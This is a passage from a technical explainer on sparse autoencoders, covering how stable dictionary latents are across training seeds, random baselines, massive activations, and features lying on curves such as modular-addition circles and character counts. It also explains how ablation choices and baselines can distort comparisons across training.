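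Features that always occur together are a more extreme case. If "starts with S" and "short" always appeared together, with strengths in a fixed ratio, the activations would contain only the sum of the two directions. A single latent along that sum would be the sparsest solution, and nothing in the activations would show how to split it. Later layers could still treat the two parts differently, because a weight matrix can respond to $f_1$ but not $f_2$.

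In the marker task, for example, a network that always answers correctly might hold both the finished sum, say 6, and a separate signal to output the token "6". The two would match on every sequence, so an SAE trained only on activations couldn't separate them. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to change one and see what the later layers do.

### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs recovered a fixed list of features that the network uses, training one twice should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize their weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity across pairs. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a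 latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30 percent of their latents. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42 percent. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight.

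The latents without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features that another SAE trained on the same activations would find.

Larger dictionaries agreed less with each other, and longer training increased agreement. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of this kind had found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the loss. It may also arise partly because some concepts lie on curves, which different dictionaries can divide in different places.

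Searching for an adding latent therefore takes more than one SAE. If a latent for the sum appears with one seed and not with the next, its absence from a single dictionary is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the sum.

### Known features and random baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a language model's activations, so researchers can't check an SAE against them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead tests SAEs on artificial activations whose features are known. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of features drawn from 3,200 random directions, with 20 features present on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the total number of features and the average number present.

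When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them, while three other current designs recovered almost none. One of the three, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as found if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Yet the three designs had an explained variance of about 67 percent. Researchers commonly judge SAEs by explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance.

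In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about one activation out of 16 and the rarest in about one out of 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent each. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, as we would expect from the loss function.

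The same study compared trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. One had fixed random decoder directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

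| Version | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the causal editing test, researchers transfer latent values from one input to another to try to change one fact without changing others. For example, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language of Paris. The trained and soft-frozen SAEs were also similarly interpretable. When a language model used a short description of a latent to predict when it would be active, it scored 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

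The study's headline claim, that random baselines match trained SAEs, is somewhat stronger than these numbers support. The claim is based on comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did best on all of them. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for predicting concepts, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

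The baselines are also less random than they sound. In two of the three versions, the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, is still trained, so it isn't surprising that the latents can respond to recognisable concepts. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Some of the ties on causal editing are also not very informative. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, trained and frozen SAEs all scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

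The result at layer 12 is harder to dismiss. An SAE whose directions had to stay close to random ones edited facts as well as one without that constraint. A good editing score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* draws a similar conclusion, and presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

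### Massive activations

Explained variance can also mislead because variance is very unevenly distributed. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take huge values at certain tokens, largely regardless of the input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the effects of these values in ten models and found that between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

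An SAE that reconstructs this one direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the first principal component. That variance was only about 0.11 percent of the total, so missing a third of it barely affected the score. Even a very low reconstruction error in the marker task therefore might not have shown whether the SAE captured the running total.

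The dominant direction also distorts rankings of which latents matter. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted the next token when each one was set to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in an SAE trained with another seed. Across the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

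Many combinations of latents can rebuild the same direction. For example, two latents might point 60 degrees to either side of the first principal component, each with strength 10. Along the component they contribute 5 each, for a total of 10. Sideways they contribute +8.7 and −8.7, which cancel. Removing one latent halves the main component and leaves a sideways contribution of 8.7 that was not in the original activation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of the top-ranked latents, this did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole latents in the four models they tested. Most of the apparent importance of these latents therefore came from the way the SAE had split up the activation.

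TopK doesn't penalize strength, so it doesn't favor one latent along the component, at strength 10, over two slanted ones with a combined strength of 20. An L1 penalty favors the single latent because its total strength is lower. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that had a match in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent.

They instead recommend removing the first principal component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. It also reduced the error outside the component, by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5 percent in the other models.

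The repair doesn't remove seed dependence across whole dictionaries, where the share of latents with a match stayed between 44 and 68 percent. In the two Gemma-2 models, where the first component holds less of the variance, the most important latents were highly reproducible even before the repair.

### What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error contains whatever the latents fail to capture, including weak and rare features, most of any component spread thinly over many directions, and the amount $\lambda/2$ by which an L1 penalty shrinks every active latent. The standard SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained missed between 12 and 33 percent of the variance, excluding the first principal component. They cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues showing that a linear function of the activation can predict much of the error. The error is therefore partly systematic, as one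 would expect if SAEs consistently drop or shrink the same features.

We can't tell from the size of the reconstruction error how much it affects the model's output. Experiments on subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B suggest that the effect can be large. In a sentence that begins "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb must be plural to agree with "girls". Researchers replaced the errors at "hate" with their average values in all but the last two layers. The model then kept only 13 percent of its preference for the correct verb form, measured relative to a baseline in which all latents and errors had their average values.

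Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought the model's preference back to between 75 and 85 percent. So the model apparently used the errors in earlier layers to compute latents in later ones. The experiment doesn't show whether those errors contained intermediate steps of the computation or just ordinary features that the earlier SAEs had missed. Averaging the errors in nearly every layer is also a drastic intervention. When only a few neighbouring early layers were treated this way, the model kept at least 80 percent of its preference.

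### The case for a useful description

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not as a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, differences between two SAEs are not a great problem, because there can be more than one good way to describe the same activations.

There is evidence that SAEs describe activations well. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, trained SAEs reconstructed activations better than every random baseline, and SAEs with 64 active latents reconstructed the part outside the first principal component better than PCA with 64 components. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the subspaces spanned by latents largely recur across seeds, even where the individual latents do not. Ma and colleagues found no genuine reasoning latent, but they consider SAEs a powerful way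 to find consistent directions and to intervene on a model.

How well this answers the criticism depends on what the SAE is for. A latent that responds to "wait" and similar words may be good enough to flag passages where a model is reasoning. But someone who looks for a latent that performs addition assumes that the dictionary's entries are the units in which the network computes, and people who take the pragmatic view have given up that assumption.

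## How does a sparse autoencoder represent a computation that lies on a curve?

Networks that learn modular addition usually place numbers on circles. A circle spans two dimensions, so a sparse autoencoder needs a group of latents to represent it. Different dictionaries can divide the same circle among their latents in different ways, and the effect of removing one latent depends on that division.

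### How networks add on a circle

A clock face adds modulo 12: three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. A network that adds modulo $p$ can do the same by placing each number $a$ at the point

$$E_a = (\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to $p$ go around the circle. Adding $b$ means rotating the point for $a$ by the angle of $b$. If $E_a = (x_a, y_a)$ and $E_b = (x_b, y_b)$, the rotated point is

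$$E_{a+b} = (x_a x_b - y_a y_b,\ \ x_a y_b + y_a x_b)$$

The network therefore has to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$. It can then give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

One circle is enough for a small modulus. With modulus 8, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.71. With modulus 59, the neighbours score 0.994, so a little noise could change the answer. Networks therefore combine several frequencies. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in a network that added modulo 59. Adding the three scores with equal weight gives 3 for the right answer and 1.94 for the best wrong answer.

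Nanda and colleagues had found the rotation algorithm in a small transformer earlier in 2023, and Zhong and colleagues called it the Clock. They also found an alternative in a transformer whose attention was fixed, so that it could only average the vectors of the two numbers before passing them to the MLP. The average is

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

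For all pairs with the same sum, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre. The network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, which divides the disc into slices, so they called this algorithm the Pizza. It gives answer $c$ the score

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, this formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

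The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre. With modulus 8 and frequency 1, for example, 1 + 5 and 2 + 6 have the same midpoint but different answers. Using more circles raised the Pizza network's accuracy from 32.8 percent with one circle to 91.4 percent with three. The Clock network needed only three circles to answer every question correctly. Some other networks used neither algorithm and placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves.

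*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how these circles produce an answer. The paper studies a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron's weights follow a cosine wave of a single frequency, and its output contains the correct score plus noise that depends on where the wave starts. Neurons of the same frequency start their waves at different points, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their outputs.

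For a simplified version of this network, He and colleagues proved that two errors remain. When the network adds $x$ and $y$, it also produces peaks at $2x$ and $2y$, each half as high as the peak at the correct answer. For 3 + 7, the main peak is at 10 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 14. The addition is therefore spread over hundreds of neurons, although it uses only 11 frequencies.

The same trigonometric products also appear in an image generator. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a model that receives pictures standing for two numbers and has to draw the picture for their sum. Its attention layer supplied the sines and cosines of the two numbers, and its feed-forward layer contained the products of those sines and cosines.

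A large language model may add within a cycle less directly. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, does this for cycles of 7, 12 or 24 steps. The model first computes an ordinary base-10 sum, using circles of several periods, and then converts the result to the cycle. The researchers isolated 28 neurons that write to these circles.

Xu did not establish which algorithm the marker networks use or look for circles in their activations. Most of the studies above also concern easier tasks with two numbers, whereas the marker networks add as many as six, and the main marker networks have no MLPs. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studied a closer task, adding four numbers modulo 47. Each neuron in the trained network again used a single frequency. But the network had a fixed number of inputs and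 an unusual activation function that raises its input to the fourth power. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the marker networks add on circles, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Eight sums on one circle

Suppose the guess is right, and a network stores the finished sum modulo 8 as one of eight points on a circle of radius 1, spaced 45 degrees apart. Later layers compute the activation's inner product with the direction of each point and select the answer with the largest one. An SAE could represent these points in several ways.

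One dictionary might have eight latents, each active on only one sum. If we zero the latent for 3, the activation moves to the centre of the circle whenever the sum is 3. All eight answers then tie, and the network has to guess. It still answers correctly on the other seven sums, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{7}{8} + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{8} = 89.1\%$$

Another dictionary might have four latents, pointing right, up, left and down. The sum 0 lies directly to the right. The sum 1 lies 45 degrees above that, so it activates the "right" and "up" latents at strength 0.71 each. Zeroing the "right" latent disrupts three of the eight sums: 0 moves to the centre, 1 moves straight up and the network reads it as 2, and 7 moves straight down and the network reads it as 6.

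A third dictionary might have sixteen latents, with two identical latents for each sum that each contribute half the strength. Zeroing one halves the length of the vector but leaves its direction unchanged. The network still gives the right answer every time, though its margin on that sum falls from 0.29 to 0.15.

| Dictionary | Removed | Sums spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 latents, two per sum | one latent | 0 of 8 | 100% |
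| 8 latents, one per sum | one latent | 1 of 8 | 89.1% |
| 4 latents, along the axes | one latent | 3 of 8 | 64.1% |
| Any of these | the whole plane | 8 of 8 | 12.5% |

Every row uses the same network and activations, so the effect of removing one latent depends on how the dictionary divides the circle. Removing the plane shows how much the network relies on it. The average can also be misleading, because with eight latents overall accuracy drops by only 11 points, but accuracy on one sum falls from 100 to 12.5 percent.

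### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied which of these solutions SAEs learn. They use "manifold" for a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the activations for one concept lie, such as a circle for the days of the week. (Xu's "execution manifold" is a set of directions in which weights move, so it is a different kind of object.)

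An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it. The group may have no more latents than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions, so the limit for a circle is two. This limit is slightly too strict for real SAEs, because their latents can't have negative strengths. An SAE needs at least three latents to surround the centre of a circle, unless the decoder's constant vector shifts the whole circle to one side.

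Otherwise, the SAE tiles the manifold with many latents, each active on part of it. The researchers distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, the latents' regions hardly overlap, as in the eight-latent dictionary above. In dilution, several latents cover each region and no small group can reconstruct the manifold, as in the sixteen-latent dictionary. Of the three dictionaries, the four-latent one comes closest to capturing the manifold.

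Their recovery theorem gives conditions that guarantee capture. The dictionary must contain a group of latents whose directions span exactly the space that holds the manifold, and no two directions in the dictionary may be too similar. If the SAE also reconstructs the manifold well, that group alone can reconstruct it with an error of the same order. For a circle, the cosine similarity between any two directions must be below one third, which means they must be more than about 70 degrees apart. Neighbouring latents in the eight-latent dictionary are only 45 degrees apart, so the theorem doesn't apply.

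The theorem assumes that a suitable group of latents exists, but does not show that training produces one. It also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that picks the best latents one by one. It therefore shows that a sparse autoencoder could capture the curve, but gives little reason to expect that a trained one will.

To test what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. Each activation had 128 dimensions and was a sum of points on four manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 of them to be active at once. Capture was best with about four active latents. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when fewer were active, and several redundant latents covered each point when many more were active. Even at the best setting, capture can't have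 been exact, because four of these manifolds span about ten dimensions on average and four latents can span at most four.

The researchers then examined Llama-3.1-8B, using five SAE designs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They collected activations for concepts such as temperatures, colours, years and days of the week. For each concept, they selected latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the selected latents could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after there were more selected latents than dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. For years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

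Dilution may also explain part of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. Bhalla and colleagues found little agreement when they compared the latents of different SAEs one by one, but strong agreement when they compared only how the SAEs' latents responded to points on a given manifold.

These manifolds also affect what the model does. Moving an activation along the temperature curve smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "burning" as the next token. This is evidence that the model uses the curve, but the intervention used directions from PCA, so it did not test a group of latents.

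### Finding the group without knowing the curve

If a computation is spread over a group of latents, comparing the latents' directions doesn't work well for finding the group. In the eight-latent dictionary, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but opposite ones have a similarity of −1, even though all eight belong to the same circle.

A better clue is which latents are active together. Bhalla and colleagues record each latent as $s_i = 1$ if it is active and $s_i = -1$ if it isn't, and fit a model from statistical physics, the Ising model:

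$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Bigr)$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures whether latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, given the activity of all the other latents. Couplings are positive between latents that jointly capture a manifold and negative between latents that shatter it, because when one of the latter is active the others are not. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that two latents belong to the same group.

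The researchers tested this on nine latents from Llama, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings clearly separated the three groups, and so did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is. Neither the similarity of the latents' directions nor the correlation of their strengths separated them. When the researchers applied the method to a whole SAE, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was.

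The test covered only nine latents, and the groups still need checking because latents for two separate concepts can also be active together when the concepts often occur together in text. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround that becomes less reliable when a latent responds to parts of several manifolds. Groups are hardest to find under dilution, which is what they observed in Llama.

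### Why training favours tiling

An SAE can lower its loss by tiling even when a few latents already reconstruct the curve perfectly. Suppose $n$ latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the two nearest ones reconstruct each point exactly. Their combined strength, averaged over the circle, is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. An L1 penalty is proportional to this number, so each additional latent lowers the loss, but by less than the one before. If the activations occupy only eight points on the circle, as in the example above, adding more than eight latents doesn't lower the loss further.

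Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after dozens. They were concerned that an SAE would keep adding latents for a common curve instead of representing rare features, if another latent for the curve lowered the average loss by more than a first latent for a rare feature. In one simulation with a single common manifold and many simple features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

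We don't know whether real SAEs waste latents on this scale. In the circle experiment, every activation had the same length. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Activations in real models might also vary in length. The results from Llama show that tiling occurs in a language model, but they don't show how many rare features it displaces.

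### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed example of tiling in a working mechanism comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width, and check whether the next word fits.

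The researchers used a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that covers several layers at once. Ten of the latents tracked the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. Two or three were active at a time, and together they approximated a twisting curve that represents counts from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95 percent of the variance of the average activations along this curve.

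The model stores the count along a curve, but a linear probe still found a direction that predicts the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A high probe score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model stores the count along a single direction.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that contains it from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, but hardly changed otherwise. They used random subspaces of the same size as a baseline. In a more precise test, they replaced the part of the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

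The comparison with the line width resembles the rotation in the Clock. An attention head compares the count at the current token with the width stored at an earlier line break. Its weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the two vectors match best when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. Several heads use different offsets because a single head can produce similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The rotation works only because the count lies on a curve in several dimensions, since a linear operation can only stretch or shift values along a single direction.

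The model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary gave a randomly chosen line-break position a higher score than a randomly chosen position without a break 91 percent of the time.

Five attention heads in the first layer each write along a nearly straight line, and their outputs add up to a curve. Estimates of the count from these five heads had an $R^2$ of 0.93, which rose to 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers. The mechanism is therefore spread across latents and attention heads, but the researchers could describe and manipulate it in a few dimensions.

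Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and interventions without looking at the latents, and made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The latents then led the team to the curves and to the attention heads that compare them. But the team also describes a "complexity tax", in which a dictionary breaks one simple shape into many interacting pieces that someone then has to put back together.

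Labels for single latents don't help much in recognizing this kind of computation. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which repeats the analysis on open models, found similar latents that rise and fall with the position in the line. Automatically generated descriptions of these latents often missed their role in counting.

### What a group of latents would show in the marker task

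In the counting study, ten latents together trace the whole curve, and no single latent isolates the count. If the marker networks store their sums on a circle, Xu's dictionary might contain a similar group of latents, although nobody has shown that it does.

Any dictionary that reconstructs activations well must preserve the circle somewhere among its latents, so finding such a group would not be enough to show that the SAE has isolated the computation. If a researcher has to find the circle by other means and then pick the latents that match it, the SAE has added little. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could identify a small group from the latents' activity alone, and if removing that group hurt performance on the task about as much as removing the plane that contains the circle.

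Even then, the group would represent the sum without showing how the network computed it. In the counting study, latents represent the count and the line width, but the network compares them using attention weights. Similarly, for addition on a circle, latents could represent the two numbers before the addition and the result after it, but an SAE trained on activations at a single layer does not model the multiplication that combines the numbers.

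## Why can removing a latent matter at one stage and not at another?

The damage from an ablation depends on how well the network already performs, which changes during training. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and its margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, so it answers correctly when the margin is above zero. Across inputs, the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Early in training, the mean margin is 0.5, and one latent contributes 0.5 to the margin on every input. Late in training, the mean is 5, and the latent contributes 2.5.

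| Stage | Mean margin before and after removal | Accuracy before and after | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 → 0 | 69.1% → 50.0% | 0.58 → 0.81 |
| Late | 5 → 2.5 | almost 100% → 99.4% | 0.01 → 0.12 |

The latent contributes five times as much late in training as early on, but removing it late lowers accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 19 early on. So the latents in Xu's experiment didn't necessarily matter more early in training, even though the largest drop in accuracy came then. The same arithmetic applies if the stages are steps of inference instead of training.

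With a mean margin of $\mu$, accuracy is $\Phi(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing a small contribution $\delta$ lowers accuracy by about $\delta\,\phi(\mu)$, where $\phi$ is the normal density. The density is 0.35 at a mean margin of 0.5 and 0.0000015 at a mean margin of 5. Removing the same contribution therefore lowers accuracy over 200,000 times as much early on, because many early answers are close to the boundary and hardly any late ones are.

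Loss is less misleading than accuracy, but it also flattens out as the margin grows. If the scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities, the loss on an input with margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. In the example, removing the latent raises the loss by 0.22 early and 0.11 late, so the latent still appears to matter less at the later stage. Only the margin shows that its effect grew fivefold. Researchers who compare stages should report margins beside accuracy, and loss too if they can.

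The latent supplies the whole margin early and half of it late, but the margin more than doubles, so the latent's contribution still grows. This doesn't show a change of mechanism, because the latent could be doing exactly the same thing at both stages while the network has become more confident and started using other evidence for the answer.

### A baseline that drifts

A study can also produce a trend by comparing the ablated network with the wrong baseline. Many researchers replace the activation $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and then remove a latent from the reconstruction. Write $M(a)$ for the margin when the network continues from activation $a$. If they compare the result with the original network, they measure

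$$M(x) - M(\hat{x} - h_j d_j) = \underbrace{M(x) - M(\hat{x})}_{\text{cost of reconstruction}} + \underbrace{M(\hat{x}) - M(\hat{x} - h_j d_j)}_{\text{effect of latent } j}$$

The effect of reconstruction error has nothing to do with latent $j$. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) excludes it by using a run on the unablated reconstruction as the baseline, so that the two runs differ only in whether the latent is present. Delisle and Tan use the same baseline.

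This matters for comparisons over training because the loss added by reconstruction can change a lot. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) trained one dictionary on three checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of the language model Pythia-1B. Replacing the middle layer's activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at the checkpoint after 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 after 4 billion and 0.54 after 286 billion. The paper attributes the small early increases to the early model's already high loss.

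Suppose that removing some latent raised the loss by 0.05 at every checkpoint. The table shows what each baseline would give.

| Training tokens | Against the unablated reconstruction | Against the original network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 4 billion | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 286 billion | 0.05 | 0.59 |

With the original network as the baseline, the latent would seem to become seven times as important, although its effect never changed.

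If researchers instead subtract $h_j d_j$ from the original activation, the original network is the right baseline. The same latent can still have different effects under the two methods, because later layers are nonlinear and start from $x$ in one case and $\hat{x}$ in the other. A study should therefore use one method throughout.

The comparison should also use the same inputs at both stages. Hoang and colleagues removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. Few latents shifted the scores in a consistent direction. For copying and rule-following tasks, the changes were mostly scattered, as expected if a latent helps to copy whatever the prompt contains. The average effect of removing a latent therefore depends on which inputs are averaged. If researchers test only inputs that the network answers correctly, as is common, the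 test set will contain mostly easy inputs at the early stage and nearly all the inputs at the late stage.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Besides zero-ablation, two common ways to remove a component are mean-ablation and resample ablation. Mean-ablation replaces the component's value with its average over many inputs, which removes the information it carries about the current input. Resample ablation replaces the value with the component's value on another, randomly chosen input, so later layers receive a normal value that may carry the wrong information.

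The three methods can give different results for the same latent. Suppose the right answer is A on half the inputs and B on the other half. A latent has strength 6 when the answer is A and 4 when it is B. Later layers add any amount above 5 to A's margin and any amount below 5 to B's margin. The rest of the network gives the right answer a margin of 2, so the total margin is 3.

| Ablation | Margin when the answer is A | Margin when the answer is B | Accuracy |
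|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Zero | −3 | 7 | 50% |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Resample | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 100% |

The network doesn't need the latent's information. Zero-ablation still does damage because a value of zero pushes later layers overwhelmingly toward B, and this damage makes the latent look indispensable.

Now suppose that earlier in training the latent had strength 2 for A and 0 for B, and later layers compared this strength with 1. The latent distinguished the answers just as well then, but zero-ablating it would have left margins of 1 and 3, so accuracy would have stayed at 100 percent. The latent would therefore appear to become much more important during training only because its average strength rose from 1 to 5.

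Zero is often a natural value for an SAE latent, since most latents are inactive on most inputs, so the example applies mainly to latents that are active nearly all the time. But even when zero is normal for a latent, it may never occur alongside the rest of the activation on a real input. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that networks can behave erratically on such activations because they weren't trained to handle these interventions.

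Their clearest example concerns normalisation. Before computing its output scores, a transformer usually divides the activation by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Ablating a component often shortens the activation, so the network divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains becomes larger. If the component contributes directly to the logit of the right token, and no other component reacts, the logit changes by

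$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's direct contribution. Suppose that change is −0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. If the original logit is 2, it falls by 0.47. If the original logit is 10, it falls by only 0.31. The same contribution would seem to lose a third of its importance if the logit grew from 2 to 10 during training.

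Rushing and Nanda measured this effect for an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in the small model Pythia-160M. They looked at the 2 percent of tokens where the head contributed most. $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the right token even though the head had contributed positively to it. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding $S$ fixed during the ablation.

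The drawback of resample ablation is noise. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used replacement values from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially between replacements. So a difference between two checkpoints could easily come from a few unusual replacements.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Removing a latent may also have little effect because something else can replace it. The simplest case is redundancy, such as when several latents track the same count. If a second latent develops late in training and can supply the same signal on its own, removing the first will matter early in training but not late, even though the first has not changed.

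In self-repair, a later component changes its output in response to the ablation. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as the sport a named player was known for. They compared two measures of an attention layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the final logit without passing through any later layer. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes the logit when all later layers can react.

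For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also break later steps, which should make the total effect larger. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. The paper calls this the Hydra effect.

Later MLPs also compensated, but differently. Some MLPs normally lower the logit of the most likely token. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit, and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the attention layer also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no backup has taken over the attention layer's job.

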